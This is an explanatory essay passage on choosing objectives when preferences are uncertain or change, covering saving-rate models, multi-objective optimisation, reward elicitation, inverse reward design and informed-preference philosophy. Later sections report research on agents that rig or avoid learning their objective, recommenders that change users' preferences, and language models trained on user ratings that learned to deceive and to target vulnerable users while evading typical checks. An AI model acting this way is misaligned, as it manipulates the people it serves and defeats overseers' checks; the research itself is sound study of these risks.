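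Few people have any feel for these numbers, but a simple model shows what they mean for saving. Suppose all output is a constant return r on capital. On the best path, nobody can raise the total by moving a little consumption from one date to another, which requires

δ + ηg = r

where g is the growth rate of consumption. So g = (r − δ)/η. If people save a share s of output, capital grows at the rate sr. Capital has to grow at the same rate as consumption, because with slower growth it would run out, and with faster growth people would pile up capital they never use. Setting sr equal to g gives

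s = (r − δ)/(ηr)

With a return of 4 per cent, the formula gives these saving rates:

| δ | η | Share of output saved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 97.5% |
| 0.1% | 2 | about 49% |
| 0.1% | 6.5 | 15% |
| 3.4% | 1 | 15% |

Dasgupta (2006), in *Accounting for well-being*, worked out the 97.5 per cent saving rate and rejected it as "patently absurd". The United Kingdom was then saving about 15 per cent. At the 97.5 per cent rate, people in an economy with capital of 100 and output of 4 would initially consume 0.1. Consumption would take about 95 years to reach 4, which they could have had from the start by saving nothing.

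Dasgupta repeats the exercise in his Encyclopedia entry, using a return of 5 per cent and adding the parameters of two other climate economists. The optimal saving rate is 98 per cent with Stern's values, 67 per cent with William Cline's (δ = 0, η = 1.5) and 40 per cent with William Nordhaus's (δ = 3 per cent, η = 1). Dasgupta calls 98 per cent outlandish, especially because the model prescribes it however poor the country is.

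The same parameters matter for climate policy. According to Dasgupta, the Review estimated the damage from an extra ton of carbon at about $310, while Nordhaus estimated it at $13. Using the Review's δ in Nordhaus's model raised his estimate to about $150, with no change in the climate science.

### Changing the ethics or changing the model

Dasgupta accepts the Review's δ but objects to its η. He argues that setting η to 1 gives almost no weight to how well-being is distributed, so people today would have to give up huge amounts for descendants who will probably be much richer. Someone who chose that value and then finds this result unacceptable may have cared about inequality all along, but picked a number that didn't express it because she had never seen what it implied.

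The obvious reply is that people should not change their ethics to fit a model's output. In his recorded discussion of the 1965 paper with Koopmans, the economist Franklin Fisher admired the work but was disturbed by its conclusions. When ethical ideas clash with a growth model, Fisher preferred to suspect the model. Economists had adopted the infinite horizon for convenience, but it was causing problems. He argued that people should moderate a goal they can't achieve, but that an equation without a solution is a reason to improve the analysis. Fisher added that, according to Koopmans, similar but milder problems arise with a finite horizon.

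Fisher's suspicion also applies to the 97.5 per cent rate, which lasts forever only because the model assumes that extra capital never becomes less productive. In the model from Koopmans's lecture, returns fall as capital accumulates, so capital approaches a fixed level and people end up consuming everything they produce net of depreciation. Someone who rejects η = 1 because of the constant-return model may be objecting to the assumption of constant returns rather than to η = 1.

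The people who recoil at the result would also have to pay for it, and Ramsey could call their reaction another failure of imagination. In *Stern, Climate Policy and Saving Rates*, Smith separates two complaints about the saving rates the Review implies. Dasgupta objects that they are higher than they should be, while Martin Weitzman objects that they are higher than the rates people actually choose. Weitzman's is the weaker ethical objection, since people may be saving too little.

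Even if decision makers are right to recoil from an optimal policy, their reaction doesn't show which parameter to change. In the table, either raising η to 6.5 or raising δ to 3.4 per cent brings saving down to 15 per cent. But with η at 6.5, an extra pound is worth about a ninetieth as much to someone who is twice as rich, and with δ at 3.4 per cent, well-being a century from now counts for about a thirtieth as much as well-being today. Many people would reject both implications. The Encyclopedia therefore recommends trying each set of ethical assumptions in several plausible worlds. Discounting looks sensible when the alternative is to save nearly everything, but in a model where production needs an exhaustible resource, it makes consumption dwindle to zero in the long run, while without discounting consumption can grow indefinitely.

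Dasgupta asked the Review for a similar check on η, and the result isn't obvious in advance. A higher η could justify spending less on the climate, because future people will probably be richer, or spending more, because a disaster could leave them much poorer.

Decision makers who see a shocking result should therefore check the model first, and revise the objective if other models give the same result. This still supports Koopmans's main point, since nobody can make these checks without seeing results. He also wanted objectives that allow for their own later revision, though he found the idea hard to formalise. Under such an objective, a decision maker would accept less now to "leave open more doors in the future", for instance by building factories that can switch products.

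### Weights first, options first, or both in turn

Koopmans compared a handful of objectives on paper, but software can now search thousands of options. Researchers in multi-objective optimisation classify their methods by when the decision maker states her preferences (Shavarani, Golabi and colleagues, 2024, *Dynamic Detection of Relevant Objectives and Adaptation to Preference Drifts*). With a priori methods, she gives each objective a weight before the search. With a posteriori methods, the computer first finds a sample of the Pareto front, the attainable options in which no goal can improve without another getting worse, and she chooses from it. With interactive methods, she sees a few options, reacts, and sees more.

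Ceyhan (2026), in *ParetoChat*, gives a small example in which a company wants deliveries to be both cheap and fast. Ten of the available options are on the front, including these six:

| Average delivery time | Total cost |
|---|---|
| 49 minutes | €5,000 |
| 39 minutes | €5,000.50 |
| 36 minutes | €9,000 |
| 35 minutes | €14,000 |
| 34 minutes | €25,000 |
| 30 minutes | €100,000 |

Suppose a manager sets the weights first by saying what a minute is worth. At either €12,000 or €18,000 a minute, the best option is 34 minutes for €25,000. At €19,000, it is 30 minutes for €100,000. A manager who hasn't seen the table can't know that going from €12,000 to €18,000 doesn't change the best option, but adding another €1,000 quadruples its cost.

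Some options on the front never have the highest weighted sum, whatever the weights. In the earlier example of earnings and quiet, plan X scored 6 and 3, plan Y scored 3 and 5, and plan Z scored 0 and 9. All three are on the front. But Y has a higher weighted sum than X only if earnings get less than 40 per cent of the weight, and a higher one than Z only if earnings get more than 57 per cent, so no weights put Y first. The decision maker who chose Y because it was closest to a displaced ideal would never have found it by adjusting weights.

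In *A practical guide to multi-objective reinforcement learning and planning*, Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) make five objections to the usual practice in reinforcement learning, which is to combine all the objectives into a single reward and adjust it by trial and error. The first is that an engineer working this way stops at the first acceptable policy, which may be far worse than others nobody looked at. They cite two studies of a controller for a clutch that should engage quickly and smoothly. The earlier study used a single reward and got acceptable results. The later one compared policies from several utility functions and found some better ones.

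Their second objection is that engineers make trade-offs that someone else should make. When a reservoir's operators balance electricity, irrigation and flood risk, the government should decide how much flooding to risk, but the engineer who sets the penalty for a flood has already guessed at the answer. The engineer must also guess how the penalty will affect behaviour, and doubling the reward for power won't necessarily double the power generated.

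The third concerns explanation. If a robot with a single reward breaks a vase, its owner can learn only that swerving would have scored 3.451 lower. If the robot had separate objectives, she could learn that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by 0.5 per cent. She could then tell whether the robot had overestimated that risk or given it too much weight.

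A sum of rewards cannot express some preferences, such as certain views about fairness between people. People also change their minds. An agent trained on one fixed reward needs retraining when they do, whereas a system with a stored set of policies can switch to another.

The first two objections are the most relevant to timing, because they concern choices made without seeing the alternatives. The third is a weaker reason to delay, since engineers could fix the weights first and still record each objective separately. The fifth holds only if the stored set includes a policy that suits the new preference.

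### Do criteria change when people see options?

Researchers in this field often claim that people learn what they want during a search, but much of the support is practical experience. Ceyhan summarises a 1997 paper by Pekka Korhonen and Jyrki Wallenius, who drew on their own practice and on experiments with people. Decision makers went back to options they had discarded, made mistakes, and gradually learned preferences they had neither known nor fixed at the start. They often stopped after a few rounds, perhaps because they were satisfied or tired, or because losses bothered them more than gains pleased them.

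*Psychological Stability of Solutions in the Multiple Criteria Decision Problems* (Kaliszewski and Michalowski, 1997) warns that detailed information about trade-offs, if badly organised, can lead people to reverse earlier preferences. Someone may pursue a large gain on one objective and forget a minimum she had set for another. The paper takes this as a starting assumption and doesn't test it. It recommends looking for a "psychologically stable" solution, which has satisfactory scores and acceptable trade-offs with the alternatives. In the delivery example, a manager who settles for 49 minutes could save ten minutes for 50 cents, so she would probably change her mind if she reconsidered. At 39 minutes, saving one more minute costs almost €1,000, so she would be much less tempted to move.

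The same pattern appears when people judge the output of language models. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shreya Shankar and colleagues watched nine practitioners use a tool that helped them write evaluation criteria and grade a model's outputs. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also showed them what their criteria should be, so they added new ones and reinterpreted old ones as they went. The researchers called this criteria drift. Some criteria seemed to depend on the particular outputs people had seen, so nobody could have written them all down beforehand. The study shows that drift happens, but nine people are too few to tell us much about how often.

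Evaluators can change their criteria for good or bad reasons. An evaluator who notices an unfamiliar kind of error and adds a rule against it has found something she had overlooked. If she drops a rule because every output breaks it, she may be lowering her standards to match a poor model. Both changes make her criteria fit the outputs better, so we can't tell them apart by a rise in agreement between criteria and grades. It would help more to ask her why she changed a rule and whether she would restore it for a better model.

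Newer software allows for such changes. Ceyhan describes a 2024 meeting scheduler by Lawless and colleagues that lets people revise their preferences after they see proposed times. A 2026 system by Ge and colleagues asks about missing information before anyone formulates the problem. Such questions are useful when an important objective has been left out, because a Pareto front shows trade-offs only between the objectives already included.

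### The costs of showing options

A full front can be too large to read. Li, Deb and Yao (2017), in *Integration of Preferences in Decomposition Multi-Objective Optimization*, point out that many of its options will be irrelevant to the decision maker and may even confuse her. The problem grows quickly with the number of objectives. One standard way of spreading a search evenly uses 91 points for three objectives and, at the same spacing, 293,930 for ten. In Ceyhan's tests, the fronts for problems with three objectives averaged about 4,900 options. Looking at each option for 30 seconds would take about 41 hours.

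Interactive methods avoid this by showing only a few options, so the result may depend on which ones. Korhonen and Wallenius reported that people's final choice may depend on where the search starts and which path it takes. Loss aversion is one possible reason. Suppose a decision maker values earnings and quiet equally but counts every loss double. If she starts at plan X, which scores 6 for earnings and 3 for quiet, switching to plan Y (3 and 5) would gain 2 and lose 3, so she stays. If she starts at Y, switching to X would gain 3 and lose 2, but the loss counts as 4, so she stays there too, and her final choice depends on which plan the software showed first.

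Starting from a poor option may help. If the decision maker starts at 3 and 3, option X offers a gain of 3 and option Y a gain of 2, with no loss from either, so she picks X. NAUTILUS, an interactive method from 2010, also starts from an inferior point. It improves the objectives step by step, while the decision maker guides the process and sees which trade-offs become unavoidable.

A user who follows a path through the options can also miss some of them. In Ceyhan's sample conversation about deliveries, the user first asked for a balanced solution and got 36 minutes for €9,000. The user then asked for about 30 minutes, and the program offered 34 minutes for €25,000. The user found this too expensive, asked for something in between, and saved the option of 35 minutes for €14,000. The program never showed that 30 minutes was attainable for €100,000. This user would surely have refused that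 option, but another user might have wanted to know about it.

As a compromise, Li and colleagues developed an algorithm that concentrates on options near the levels the decision maker asks for, and can also keep the extremes of the front in view so that she knows the range. Another safeguard that takes little effort is to run the search twice from different starting points. If the two runs lead her to different results, the analyst should show her both side by side before she fixes an objective.

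### Algorithms that look for drift

Interactive methods also have to deal with outdated answers. An algorithm that learns from a decision maker's rankings usually assumes that they all reflect one set of preferences. If she changes her mind halfway through, the early rankings steer the search towards options she no longer wants.

Shavarani and colleagues describe several ways to handle changing preferences. An algorithm by Battiti and Passerini gives old answers less weight. Taylor and colleagues keep an archive of earlier solutions, so that when preferences change, the search can restart from those closest to the new target. Shavarani and colleagues' own method uses the rankings to detect a change, then discards answers that are outdated or conflict with newer ones.

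They also use the rankings to work out which objectives matter to her. An objective is "hidden" if she cares about it but the optimiser isn't using it, such as the noise from night shifts at project B. Their earlier method looked for objectives whose scores were related to her rankings. It sometimes dropped an important objective after the search had brought it to its best level, because an objective that no longer varies can't explain why she ranks one option above another. The newer version guards against this.

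In the simulations, these methods significantly improved the solutions. However, the decision makers were utility functions that the researchers altered partway through. The results therefore show that an algorithm can follow a change in preferences once it happens, but not how people's preferences change or whether the later preferences deserve more authority.

A decision maker's answers are also noisy, so they may conflict even when her preferences haven't changed. A program that discards the older answer after every conflict will throw away a lot of good information. It could instead show her both answers and ask which one she stands by.

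### A search by conversation

Most interactive methods still require numbers or technical classifications. In Wierzbicki's reference-point methods, the decision maker names a target level for each objective. In NIMBUS, she looks at a solution and says which objectives should improve, which should stay the same and which may get worse. Ceyhan's program ParetoChat lets her make requests in ordinary language, such as "this is too expensive, try something faster". A language model translates each request into weights, priorities, limits or target levels, and ordinary optimisation software finds a solution. The program then explains this translation so that she can correct it.

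Ceyhan compared the three methods using a simulated decision maker. A language model requested solutions, and a separate tool scored each one with a value function that neither the model nor the search method had access to. One set of problems involved choosing items for a knapsack to score well on three objectives, with a weighted sum as the value function. Each method had 30 runs. The last column gives the average loss of value compared with the best option on the front, as a percentage of the difference in value between the best and worst options there.

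| Method | Solutions examined per run | Runs that found the best option | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference point | 18.1 | 7 | 1.6% |
| NIMBUS | 17.8 | 0 | 6.4% |
| ParetoChat | 6.1 | 1 | 4.2% |
| ParetoChat, with instructions to continue for at least 15 rounds | 10.9 | 9 | 1.7% |

ParetoChat needed about a third as many solutions as the other methods and still beat NIMBUS. With longer sessions, it roughly matched the reference-point method, though Ceyhan didn't ask for longer sessions with the other two. It did worse when the value function was nonlinear, with the largest average loss of the three methods on every type of problem. Each run in this set also took nearly five minutes of computing, compared with about half a minute for the others.

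The simulated decision maker had to discover its preferences by trying solutions, but the value function behind the scores never changed. The tests therefore measure how well each method finds a fixed preference. They can't show whether conversation makes people's preferences more stable, or whether persuasive explanations sway them. Ceyhan accepts that real preferences may be incomplete and develop as people learn what is attainable, and treats the value functions only as a benchmark.

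Ceyhan also used the program on past data from the delivery company Just Eat Takeaway, where software assigns orders to couriers. In one case with 449 orders, the user asked it to minimise delivery delay. The program gave delay 80 per cent of the weight and found a solution with 288 minutes of total delay. When the user asked for the minimum, it returned the same solution. When the user asked again, it raised the weight to 90 per cent and reached 285 minutes. It gave delay absolute priority only after the user named the technical method for doing so, and the result was still 285. The misunderstanding added only three minutes of delay, but the user had to know the jargon to correct it, although the program was supposed to make such knowledge unnecessary.

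Ceyhan plans to have managers explore past cases like this one, infer their preferences from the sessions, and give them to the software that assigns orders in real time. The managers would then see what is attainable before anyone fixes the objective, but only for past days. For every minute of travel saved, moving from the balanced solution to the one with the shortest pickup journeys added about 3.7 minutes of delivery delay in one city and 9 in the other. A manager who accepts the first trade-off may well refuse the second, so weights inferred from one city could produce assignments that she would reject in the other.

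## Can an optimiser act on an uncertain objective without steering it?

An analyst can keep every set of weights that fits the delivery manager's choices, rather than committing to one, and look for a policy that does reasonably well under all of them. This is sensible when the right objective is fixed and the optimiser can only discover it, but becomes risky when the optimiser's actions can change that objective.

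### The smallest worst-case loss

Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, used a rule called minimax regret to choose policies when the reward function is uncertain. The regret of a policy f under a candidate reward function r is the gap between its score and the best score that any policy g could get under r:

Regret(f, r) = max over g of Score(g, r) − Score(f, r)

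The analyst works out each policy's largest regret across all the candidates, then picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

In the example of the two projects, A would earn 6 and B, with its night shifts, would earn 7. Suppose the analyst doesn't know whether the decision maker cares about the neighbours. If she does, their lost sleep lowers B's value to her by 1.5.

| Policy | Score if only earnings count | Score if neighbours count too | Largest regret |
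|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Run B with night shifts | 7 | 5.5 | 0.5 |

If the analyst has to pick one, minimax regret favours B, which leaves her at most 0.5 below the best option's score. Maximin, another cautious rule, compares the worst scores and favours A, whose worst score is 6 against B's 5.5. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) warns that people sometimes confuse the two rules, which agree only in special cases.

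Suppose the analyst knows only that the lost sleep lowers B's value to her by between 0 and 1.5. Regan and Boutilier would ask a "bound query", such as whether the reduction is at least 0.75. If she says no, B is worth more than 6.25 and beats A whatever the exact reduction, so the analyst can stop asking. If she says yes, B is worth between 5.5 and 6.25. A's largest possible regret is then 0.25, which is smaller than B's, and the analyst asks again. People find such numbers hard to judge, but the analyst can turn the question into a choice between a sure outcome and a lottery.

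Regan and Boutilier's program selects questions about rewards that are still very uncertain and that the current policy, or its strongest alternative, would often collect. They tested it on 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each. On average, it found a near-optimal policy after fewer than 50 questions and a provably optimal one after fewer than 100. About 68 per cent of the original uncertainty about the rewards remained, but it no longer affected the choice of policy. In a larger problem about sharing computing resources between two servers, regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered 12 per cent of the possible pairs of state and action.

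A simulated user gave all the answers without error. Real people may make mistakes, and they may also rate a state partly for what it leads to. Regan and Boutilier mention this second problem but don't solve it. In the three-state environment, the same confusion of reward with value made the worst policy look best. Their guarantee therefore holds only if people can report reward separately from value.

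The choice also depends on which policies are available. Suppose someone proposes project C, a playground that earns 3 but is worth 7 if the neighbours count. The largest regret stays at 1 for A, rises to 1.5 for B, and is 4 for C. Minimax regret now selects A, although the values of A and B haven't changed.

### Learning weights that last

Later researchers looked for easier questions and more reusable answers. *Reducing the Number of Queries in Interactive Value Iteration* argues that bound queries are hard to answer and that finding the policy with minimax regret is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large problem. It improves on a 2013 method by Weng and Zanuttini, in which a person compares bundles of rewards, such as one small and one large reward against two medium ones. The improved version delays each question as long as possible, because later calculations may make it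 unnecessary.

In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) point out that a limit on regret for one set of attainable outcomes generally doesn't carry over to another, so they estimate the weights directly. In their study, 26 people compared possible results of the US system for allocating donor hearts, such as years of life gained, survival on the waiting list and transplant rates for disadvantaged patients. Each person answered about 40 questions, and the weights learned from those answers correctly predicted 76 per cent of answers to ten further questions.

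The researchers averaged these weights and trained an allocation policy to maximise the result. In a simulation based on real 2019 records, the policy achieved 95 per cent of the score that perfect foresight would have allowed, compared with 66 per cent for the current US policy. But a simple rule that gave each heart to the patient with the most years of life to gain reached 92 per cent, so most of the improvement didn't require carefully elicited weights. Participants compared hypothetical results that didn't have to be attainable. This makes the weights easier to reuse when medicine or the supply of hearts changes, but participants answered without the benefit of seeing what was possible.

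### A stated objective as evidence

Designers often write an objective with particular situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that a robot should treat the objective as evidence about what the designer wants in those situations, and remain uncertain about what the designer wants in others. In the paper's example, Alice writes a reward for a robot that should reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She tests the reward on maps of dirt and grass, without considering lava.

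Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of steps on each type of ground. The robot assigns each set of weights w a probability:

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w·φ̃) / Z(w)

Here w̃ is the reward Alice wrote, M̃ is the environment she had in mind, and φ̃ contains the average features of the behaviour that w̃ produces there. So w·φ̃ is how good that behaviour would be if w were the true reward. A higher β means the robot trusts Alice more as a designer. Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every reward she could have written, so w becomes more probable only if her choice scores well under w compared with the alternatives.

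Alice's maps contain no lava, so weights of −10, 0 and 10 on lava all fit her reward equally well. Uncertainty alone won't keep the robot out of the lava, because if the three weights are equally likely, their average is 0, and a robot that maximises expected reward will take a short cut across lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot plan for the worst plausible weights.

Planning for the worst case requires a reference point, because adding a constant to every option's features can change which option has the best worst case, even though it doesn't change which is best on average. The robot was tested with several reference points and did best when it compared each plan with typical behaviour on the training maps.

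In the main tests, lava covered 5 per cent of the new maps. Robots that used inverse reward design entered it much less often than robots that took the reward literally, even when they had only raw sensor readings. All the methods did worse when software first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, because it could mistake lava for a target. The researchers generated the flawed rewards themselves, so the tests don't show whether the formula describes how people make mistakes. The researchers also point out that a robot this cautious would avoid good things it hadn't seen before, such as a pot of gold.

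Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, extended the idea to designers who write a separate reward for each environment. Each reward then counts as independent evidence about one true reward, so the program multiplies the probabilities:

P(θ | all the rewards) ∝ P(θ) × Π P(θ̃ᵢ | θ, M̃ᵢ)

θ is a candidate for the true reward, and θ̃ᵢ is the reward the designer wrote for environment M̃ᵢ. In studies with 30 and 60 people, designing rewards separately took 51 per cent less time on average than designing one reward for all the environments. The results also had 70 per cent less regret in new environments. The advantage was clearest when each environment contained three or four of the five relevant features, and it disappeared when each contained only two or all five.

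Participants could see the target route, so they only had to find numbers that would produce it. The studies therefore show that separate design makes a known aim easier to express, but they don't test whether it helps people who are unsure what they want.

These methods are now mainly of historical interest, but researchers have continued to develop the ideas. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that the true reward may be one the designer could not have written, and *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) again combines the inference with cautious planning. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) selects training situations with high regret, meaning those where the agent does much worse than it could. In these situations, a proxy and the true goal often conflict. In one game, agents trained this way learned the true goal even though only 1 per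 cent of ordinary levels distinguished it from the proxy. The method requires a trainer who can already score the true goal.

### People who are still learning

Most of these methods assume that the person already knows what is best by her own standards. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. It models a person who has a fixed reward function but is still learning which actions serve it, and an observer who sees only what she does.

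How much the observer can learn about her rewards depends on how she learns. If we know only that her average loss per step shrinks towards zero, the observer can do almost as well as she does by copying her last action, but no method can be sure of recovering her rewards. For example, a viewer who settles on thrillers shows that she likes them best, but not whether comedies are a close second, which would matter if the thrillers ran out. If she instead keeps choosing with some noise, and picks better options more often according to a known formula, her long-run choices reveal how the rewards compare.

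### Choosing whom to ask

An optimiser that acts while it is still learning its objective may be able to choose which answer it gets. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) give the example of a child who asks one parent for career advice and adopts the answer as a goal. The goal of being a banker is easy to satisfy and yields a reward of 10, while the goal of being a doctor yields 1. The child wants as much reward as possible from whichever goal they adopt.

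| What the parents would answer | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Type of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same thing, with either answer equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Independent answers, each equally likely | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| "Banker" from the mother, "doctor" from the father | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

Learning is uninfluenceable if facts about the environment determine how likely each reward function is to be the right one, and the agent's history h serves only as evidence about those facts. In symbols, where μ is a possible environment,

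P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

Learning is unriggable if the average of the reward functions the agent might end up with is the same whatever policy it follows, and riggable otherwise. In the second row of the table, neither parent is more likely to say "banker", so the child can't push the result in a chosen direction. But when the parents disagree, the child's goal depends on which parent the child asked, so facts about the parents alone don't determine it.

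All uninfluenceable learning is unriggable. As a partial converse, Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable process leads to the same optimal behaviour as some uninfluenceable process, perhaps over a larger set of environments. An unriggable process can still lead to perverse behaviour. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can arrange to be rewarded for the other side's win instead. Its goal is equally likely to be a white win whether or not it switches, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will switch, because it can then earn the reward by losing on purpose, which is much easier than winning.

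Worse, riggable learning can lead an agent to accept a certain loss by every standard it might learn. In the third row of the table, suppose asking the mother also costs 1, whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 available after asking the father. Yet asking the father would have scored 1 more by both the banker's standard and the doctor's. By the main theorem, a learning process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its reward functions would make the agent's best policy accept such a loss, so an agent with an unriggable process never does.

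The agent may even avoid learning its objective. Armstrong and colleagues built a small grid in which an agent could ask two parents whether it should become a banker or a doctor, and could collect money for the first career or a stethoscope for the second. In one version, the agent's model correctly predicted that both parents would say "doctor". But until the agent asked, its objective gave each career half the weight, so going straight for the money scored 5 − 0.1 = 4.9. The agent therefore never asked, and it scored −0.1 by the correct objective.

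Their remedy is to define the objective by what would have happened without the agent's interference. For example, an agent could maximise the reward that someone would have written down in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. It could still forge a message, but the forgery wouldn't change its objective.

The remedy prevents steering, but the designer must choose the right hypothetical situation in advance, including how much the decision maker should know. That choice can change the result, because the decision maker in the two-project example ranked A first, then B, then A again as she learned more. Armstrong and colleagues accept that the remedy leaves a lot to settle beforehand, and that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

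### When the system changes the person

The parents' opinions in the career example were fixed before anyone asked, but *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) considers systems that change what people want. In its main example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories and rates the first one at −100. Seeing it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one at 100. The total is positive by the third, so a system that maximises the sum of his ratings as he gives them will convert him.

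They prove a general version for cases where one irreversible step changes the person. If the changed person can have a higher long-run average reward than the unchanged person could, a system that plans far enough ahead will make the change. Planning over a shorter period doesn't reliably prevent influence, because some influence increases reward immediately. Clickbait, for instance, gets attention right away, even though it loses trust later.

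Carroll and colleagues then compare eight criteria for what the system should maximise.

| Criterion | Where it fails |
|---|---|
| The person's evaluation at each moment | The system gains by making the person easier to please |
| The person's final evaluation of everything | Earlier objections count for nothing, so the system gains by winning the person over |
| The person's initial evaluation | It can lock in early views, or lead to a life the person comes to hate |
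| The evaluations the person would have had without the system | It gives up on helping people improve their values, and some harmful influence remains |
| Evaluation at each moment, with no influence allowed | Doing nothing is often the only option left |
| Evaluation of the next step only | It still allows clickbait, and the system is less capable |
| One privileged evaluation, such as that of an ideally informed self | Someone has to choose it, and the system may still push the person away from it |
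| No possible self may be worse off than if the system did nothing | Doing nothing may be the only policy that qualifies |

Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit to show how the third criterion, which sounds the safest, can go wrong. In their example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial wish will push him into poetry and keep him there.

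These examples prove that each criterion can fail, but they don't show how often it will. Several criteria also require predicting what would have happened without the system, which may be hard. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a theory of whose wishes count.

An experiment also shows that training can reward manipulation. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on ratings from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the models learned to target them and behaved well with everyone else, so a check on typical conversations could easily miss the problem. These models manipulated users to get good ratings, which need not involve a lasting change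 in what anyone wants. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of such lasting changes, which it calls "preference laundering", where a system slowly shifts people's wishes towards its own objectives while appearing to serve them.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes capping the difference between the preferences expected under the system's policy and those expected under a baseline policy, both at each step and in total. This is more flexible than banning all influence, but the size of a change is a poor guide to whether it is legitimate. A little flattery might stay within the cap, while accurate news about project B might exceed it because the news reverses the decision maker's ranking at once.

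### Missing objectives and missing facts

Keeping several candidate objectives helps only if at least one of them is roughly right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that describes terrain by its red, green and blue values. If every candidate reward is a weighted sum of those three numbers, probably none of them expresses what Alice wants. In that case, more evidence would only lead the robot to the least bad candidate.

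An analyst can add a catch-all for missing objectives, but then needs to know how much could be lost under them. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) works this out for unlisted states of the world, and the same arithmetic applies to unlisted objectives. In the first table, the largest regret was 1 for A and 0.5 for B. If each listed objective has a weight of 1 and an unlisted one has a weight of 0.1, B remains the better choice as long as it could score at most 10 less than A under the unlisted objective, since its weighted regret there is then no more than 1. If the possible loss has no limit, the analyst can't rely on the original ranking.

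In other cases the list is complete, but no fact determines which objective is right. An analyst might know both of Bob's reward functions and exactly what would lead him from one to the other, yet the two functions would still have different optimal policies. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the difficulty comes from changing preferences and would remain even if we knew everyone's preferences perfectly. The analyst could weight each function by one half, but those weights would be an ethical judgement rather than probabilities. Asking Bob wouldn't settle which function is right either, because his answer depends on whether he has already seen the conspiracy theories.

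## Which preferences should count when they change?

Bob didn't want to see conspiracy theories until he had seen one, so a system that serves him has to follow either his earlier preference or his later one. Many changes of mind are easier to judge. When the decision maker switched from project A to project B because she learned that B would finish ahead, her earlier self had no reason to object, since she would also have wanted B if she had known.

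An overlooked consideration usually passes the same test, as the night shifts did when they made her put A first again. In both cases the later ranking should count more because it rests on better information, not because it came later. The customer also changed her mind after a chatbot persuaded her that a cheap television had 8K, but her earlier view deserved more trust.

Changed tastes can fail the test. Suppose someone had warned the decision maker, while she was still happy with a guaranteed 6, that learning a 7 was possible would make the 6 feel like failure. She might well have asked not to hear the news. Her later self could reply that she used to settle for too little, and the two could disagree without either being wrong about any fact.

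### What a better-informed self would want

Informed-preference theories hold that what is good for a person is what she would want if she knew enough. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) gives two reasons not to rely on what people want now. A woman may long to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that the marriage would be unhappy. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may have no desire for it, even though she would love it.

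Richard Brandt (1979) held that the desires that count are those that would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Peter Railton's 1986 version, quoted in *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), relies on an idealized version of a person A, called A+, who reasons without error and knows everything about A's psychology and circumstances. The desires that count are those A+ would want A to have, given A's actual position. Railton does not use A+'s desires for itself because A+ knows things that A doesn't. For example, A+ has no use for a guidebook but would want A to carry one.

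The theory gives a plausible answer about Bob. If the conspiracy theories are false, a fully informed Bob wouldn't believe them, and would probably agree with the Bob who didn't want to see them. The theory is less helpful when information itself changes tastes. A+ knows about the possible 7, so A+ may also feel that a 6 is a failure, and can hardly judge that feeling neutrally.

David Enoch asks why anyone who thinks desires make things good should prefer informed desires to actual ones. We replace a watch's flat battery because the watch is meant to track a time that doesn't depend on it. If its reading determined the time, a flat battery couldn't make it wrong. Sobel replies that information instead lets a person respond to the option as it really is. Ice cream tasters cleanse their palates so that they taste the ice cream and not the toothpaste, which doesn't require a correct favourite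 flavour. This seems a good answer, but it assumes that one person can sample all the options, as a taster can sample all the flavours.

Connie Rosati doubts that anyone could fully appreciate different whole lives and still choose between them. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's article on the subject, explains that choosing liquorice ice cream leaves a person's tastes as they were, whereas a life of sympathy for others and a life of obtuseness each produce a different sort of person. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to adapt so completely to each that they would have no character of their own on which to base a preference. Rosati also argues that the adviser's wishes may not matter to the person advised. Someone who lacks the empathy to understand how frank criticism hurts her friends may not care what an empathetic version of herself would want.

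Sobel had already called the full-information approach unworkable in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994). *Against utilitarianism*, a summary by the writer Gwern, distinguishes two ways an adviser might learn about lives by living them. A "serial" adviser lives one after another and remembers them all, but someone who remembers ten lives can't find out what it is like to have known only one village. An "amnesia" adviser forgets each life before starting the next, but may give conflicting verdicts at different times, with no obvious way to choose between them.

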